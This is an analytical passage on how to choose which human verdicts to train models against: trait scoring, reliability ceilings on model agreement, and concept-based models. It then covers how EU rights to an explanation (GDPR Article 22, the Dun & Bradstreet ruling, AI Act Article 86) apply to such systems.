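People can borrow part of the formula's method by scoring separate qualities before forming an overall view. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes how he redesigned interviews for the Israeli army in the 1950s. Interviewers' general impressions had predicted little about how recruits would perform. Kahneman made the interviewers score six traits one at a time, then imagine the recruit as a soldier and give an overall score. The sum of the six scores predicted performance much better than the old impressions had, and the overall score did as well as the sum.

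Scoring the parts should also make judges more consistent, because random errors partly cancel. If each of six scores has a typical error of 1 point and the errors are independent, their average has a typical error of 1/√6, or 0.41 points. Halo effects weaken this benefit. If the errors correlate at 0.3, the figure is

√((1 + 5 × 0.3) / 6) ≈ 0.65

If a teacher decides that an essay is good and then fills in six matching scores, the scores all reflect one judgment. To avoid this problem, Kahneman's interviewers had to finish assessing one trait before starting the next.

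The evidence that scoring traits before making an overall judgment improves consistency is weaker than the evidence for formulas. Li and Ng's annotators scored ten traits before the overall grade and agreed well on the grade, but no comparison group graded the same essays without scoring traits. Kahneman's example is about how well interviewers predicted performance, and a more accurate judge doesn't necessarily agree more with other judges.

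### When the verdict is the only standard

Researchers could check a hiring decision against the person's later work, but no later event shows whether a comment broke a forum's rule. The standard is therefore the moderators' considered view. If moderators have thought carefully about comments that quote a slur in order to report it, and agree that these comments should stay up, then a formula that removes them applies the rule wrongly.

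This reply limits what the hiring studies can show, but the two kinds of task are more alike than they seem. The studies often measured job performance by a supervisor's rating, which is also a human judgment. The supervisor had seen the person do the job, while the expert had judged from evidence such as tests, interviews and assessment exercises. In those cases, the formula predicted the supervisor's later rating better than the expert did.

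A forum could run the same comparison. Hurried moderators would answer the concept questions and give an overall verdict on each comment. A separate panel would then spend half an hour on each comment, discuss it and decide. If a formula based on the hurried answers predicted the panel's decisions better than the hurried verdicts did, training a model to match those verdicts would be a mistake. If the hurried verdicts predicted the decisions better, they would contain information that the concepts did not capture.

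Some decisions mix prediction with evaluation. A parole board has to estimate the chance that a prisoner will commit another crime and decide how much risk justifies keeping someone in prison. Researchers can check only the estimate, and a formula's success at estimating risk doesn't qualify it to decide how much risk is acceptable.

People can also choose the weights directly. When there is too little data to fit a formula, Kuncel and colleagues suggest taking the weights from earlier research or the pooled judgment of several experts. Moderators could agree in advance that a threat counts for more than an obscenity, and test the weights on difficult comments. The concept-to-label map would then encode a policy they endorse. If the map's label later differed from a moderator's quick verdict, the moderator might accept that the policy was right.

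### Which human verdict to match

A dataset's "human judgment" may be one person's quick verdict, the average of a panel's verdicts, or a reflective verdict. People reach a reflective verdict after they have considered objections, compared similar cases and thought about the rule's purpose. The difference between a quick and a reflective verdict has two parts:

quick verdict = reflective verdict + shared error + individual error

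Averaging many quick verdicts removes most of the individual error, but none of the shared error. If hurried readers tend to miss sarcasm, the average of a thousand of their verdicts will still reflect that mistake. Balagopalan and colleagues collected 20 verdicts per item, and the resulting panel averages could still contain shared errors. Li and Ng's essay scores are somewhat closer to reflective verdicts, because the annotators discussed their differences.

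An average can also hide a disagreement about values. Suppose that 60 moderators would always keep a comment in which a member of a targeted group reclaims a slur, and 40 would always remove it. Each moderator is consistent, so the disagreement is not random error. The average gives a removal probability of 0.4, which is neither group's view. A majority vote would keep the comment, while a rule that lets any moderator veto it would remove it. Someone has to choose between these procedures, and that choice is part of the norm the model learns. More reflection might bring the groups closer together, but it might also make each more certain.

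### The ceiling set by human disagreement

Disagreement also limits how closely any model can match a single judge. Treat each judge's score as a shared judgment plus an independent individual error. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the shared judgment, and it equals the correlation between two judges. A perfect model would output the shared judgment exactly. Its correlation with one judge would be

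standard deviation of the shared judgment / standard deviation of the judge's scores = √reliability

If reliability is 0.6, this model's correlation with the judgments can be at most √0.6, or about 0.77. The remaining variation is individual error, which a model cannot predict from the case.

Kuncel and colleagues divide by the same square root to estimate how strongly a test would correlate with job performance if the measure of performance were perfectly reliable. For a measure with a reliability of 0.60 and an observed correlation of 0.25, the estimate is 0.25/0.77, or 0.32.

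Averaging the scores of several judges raises the ceiling. The reliability of the average of *n* judges is *n* × 0.6 / (1 + (*n* − 1) × 0.6), which gives these figures:

| Judges in the panel | Reliability of their average | Highest correlation for a perfect model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 20 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The same model can therefore score much higher against a panel than against one judge. Matching the agreement between two people is also a lower standard than reaching the ceiling. If two judges correlate at 0.60, the ceiling is about 0.77. A model that correlates with single judges at 0.65 does better than another judge would, but its correlation with the shared judgment is only 0.65/0.77, or 0.84.

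In Li and Ng's essay results, human trait scores predicted the overall score with an agreement of 0.82, while two annotators agreed at 0.81. If their measure behaves roughly like a correlation, a perfect predictor could reach about 0.90 (√0.81) against one annotator's scores, and the maximum should be higher against scores that annotators settled by discussion. The ten traits may therefore leave out more than the similarity of 0.82 and 0.81 suggests, although errors in the trait scores and the limits of a linear formula could also explain why agreement fell short of the maximum.

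The lens equation can help to separate individual error from missing concepts if a second moderator's verdict takes the place of the outcome. Suppose that two moderators' severity scores correlate at 0.6. The same concept formula fits both moderators, and correlates with each one's scores at 0.7. Then

0.6 = 0.7 × 0.7 + *C* × (1 − 0.7²)

and *C* is about 0.22. The moderators tend to depart from the formula on the same comments and in the same direction, so they are probably responding to something that the concepts or the formula miss. If the formula correlated with each at 0.77, *C* would be about zero, and the departures would look like individual error.

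A positive *C* can reflect good judgment or a shared bias. Both moderators may have noticed that a comment quotes a slur, or both may be harsher on an unfamiliar dialect. To find out which, the developers would have to read the comments on which both moderators depart from the formula in the same direction. They could then add quotation to the list and refuse to add dialect, just as they could refuse a shortcut found with Agrawal and colleagues' method.

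### The value of reasons

Even if a strict model matches considered verdicts less closely, people may be entitled to decisions they can understand and dispute. Someone who doesn't know why a bank refused them a loan can't tell whether it relied on a false record. Stated reasons also let people change their behaviour and let the public object to the rule itself.

Clear reasons may also improve accuracy once appeals are counted. Suppose a strict model makes 30 mistakes in 1,000 comments and a model with a side channel makes 10. If clear reasons lead to appeals that fix 80 percent of the strict model's mistakes, and appeals fix only 30 percent of the other model's, the strict model ends up with 6 mistakes and the other with 7. But 80 percent is probably optimistic. When Bogani and colleagues let people edit concepts, participants changed at most a third of the wrong values. The case for giving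 reasons is stronger if it rests on what people are owed than on how many mistakes they will catch.

A strict model with yes-or-no values also treats comments consistently, but this treatment is only as fair as the list of concepts. The model's errors may fall mainly on one group, such as people who reclaim a slur that others use against them. That group could reasonably prefer a less transparent model that left their comments alone.

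### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives such claims legal force in some cases. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows them if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person may demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

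These rules can apply even when a person makes the final decision. The EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to give someone a contract, according to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, by the law firm Arthur Cox.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because she failed an automated credit check. The company that ran the check then gave her information implying that her credit was very good. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data.

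The court said it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. If the company claimed its method was a trade secret, it would still have to show the information to a regulator or court, which would decide how much she could see.

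The European Commission has since proposed changes to Article 22. A draft compromise in the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop those changes, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by the digital rights network EDRi.

*Article 86* of the EU's AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) gives people a separate right to an explanation. It covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk AI systems listed in the act's Annex III, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22, this right also covers decisions that are not solely automated. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same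 right.

The right to an explanation under Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but its practical effect is uncertain. In July 2026, the European Union adopted the AI Omnibus, which postponed the rules for classifying and regulating Annex III systems until 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Article 86* page places the right in a different chapter, on enforcement and remedies, so the Omnibus did not postpone it. However, the right depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules that define high-risk systems don't yet apply. A person who asks for an explanation before December 2027 may therefore face an argument about whether they can use the right.

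The amended act generally covers systems already in use before the high-risk rules begin to apply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

Annex III covers areas such as employment, education and access to essential services (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026), so it could cover a system that grades exams. It does not list forum moderation, and the removal of one comment will seldom be significant enough for Article 22. The Digital Services Act, however, requires hosting services to give users reasons when they remove content.

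### Whether a list of concepts would satisfy the law

A strict bottleneck with a few yes-or-no concepts seems well suited to the court's test. The company could tell a person which concepts counted against them and which change would have reversed the decision. This would describe the procedure the second stage used, because that stage receives only the concepts.

The same list could mislead if the concept values leak or the model has a side channel. Suppose a credit model displays "stable income: present" and "missed payments: absent", but a side channel lowers the score because of the applicant's address. The display would imply good credit even though the model refused the contract, much as happened to the Austrian customer. An explanation that left out the address would not meet the court's standard, even if every displayed concept were correct.

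Concepts can also be too abstract to explain a decision. The court requires that people be able to understand which of their personal data the system used. An applicant who is told "You would have qualified if you were financially stable" still doesn't know whether the problem was a missed bill, a recent move or someone else's debt in the file. The company would also have to connect the concept to the data, and that connection depends on a detector that nobody can interpret. A list of 112 concepts and their weights could also fail the requirement because it is too complex.

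The ruling does not require a bottleneck. A company with an end-to-end model could change one item in a person's file, or delete a sentence from a comment, then run the model again and report the new result. The law supports accurate and usable explanations, which a strict bottleneck makes easier to give.

Article 86 could require more than any of these models can provide. If a teacher sees a model's eight trait scores and then assigns a grade, the main elements of the decision include the teacher's reasons, but the trait scores explain only the system's part. The consumer organisation BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. To challenge a grade, a student would need to know whether the teacher followed the scores or departed from them, and why.

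An accurate explanation can also leave a person with nothing to correct. Someone who quoted a slur to report it would see "contains a slur: present", which is true. To win the appeal, they would have to show that the rule needs an exception, but a reviewer who could only edit concept values could not grant one. The right to human intervention, where it applies, helps here only if the reviewer can consider more than the listed concepts. Such reviews could also provide carefully considered judgments for improving the model, but mostly on cases brought by people with the time and confidence to appeal.
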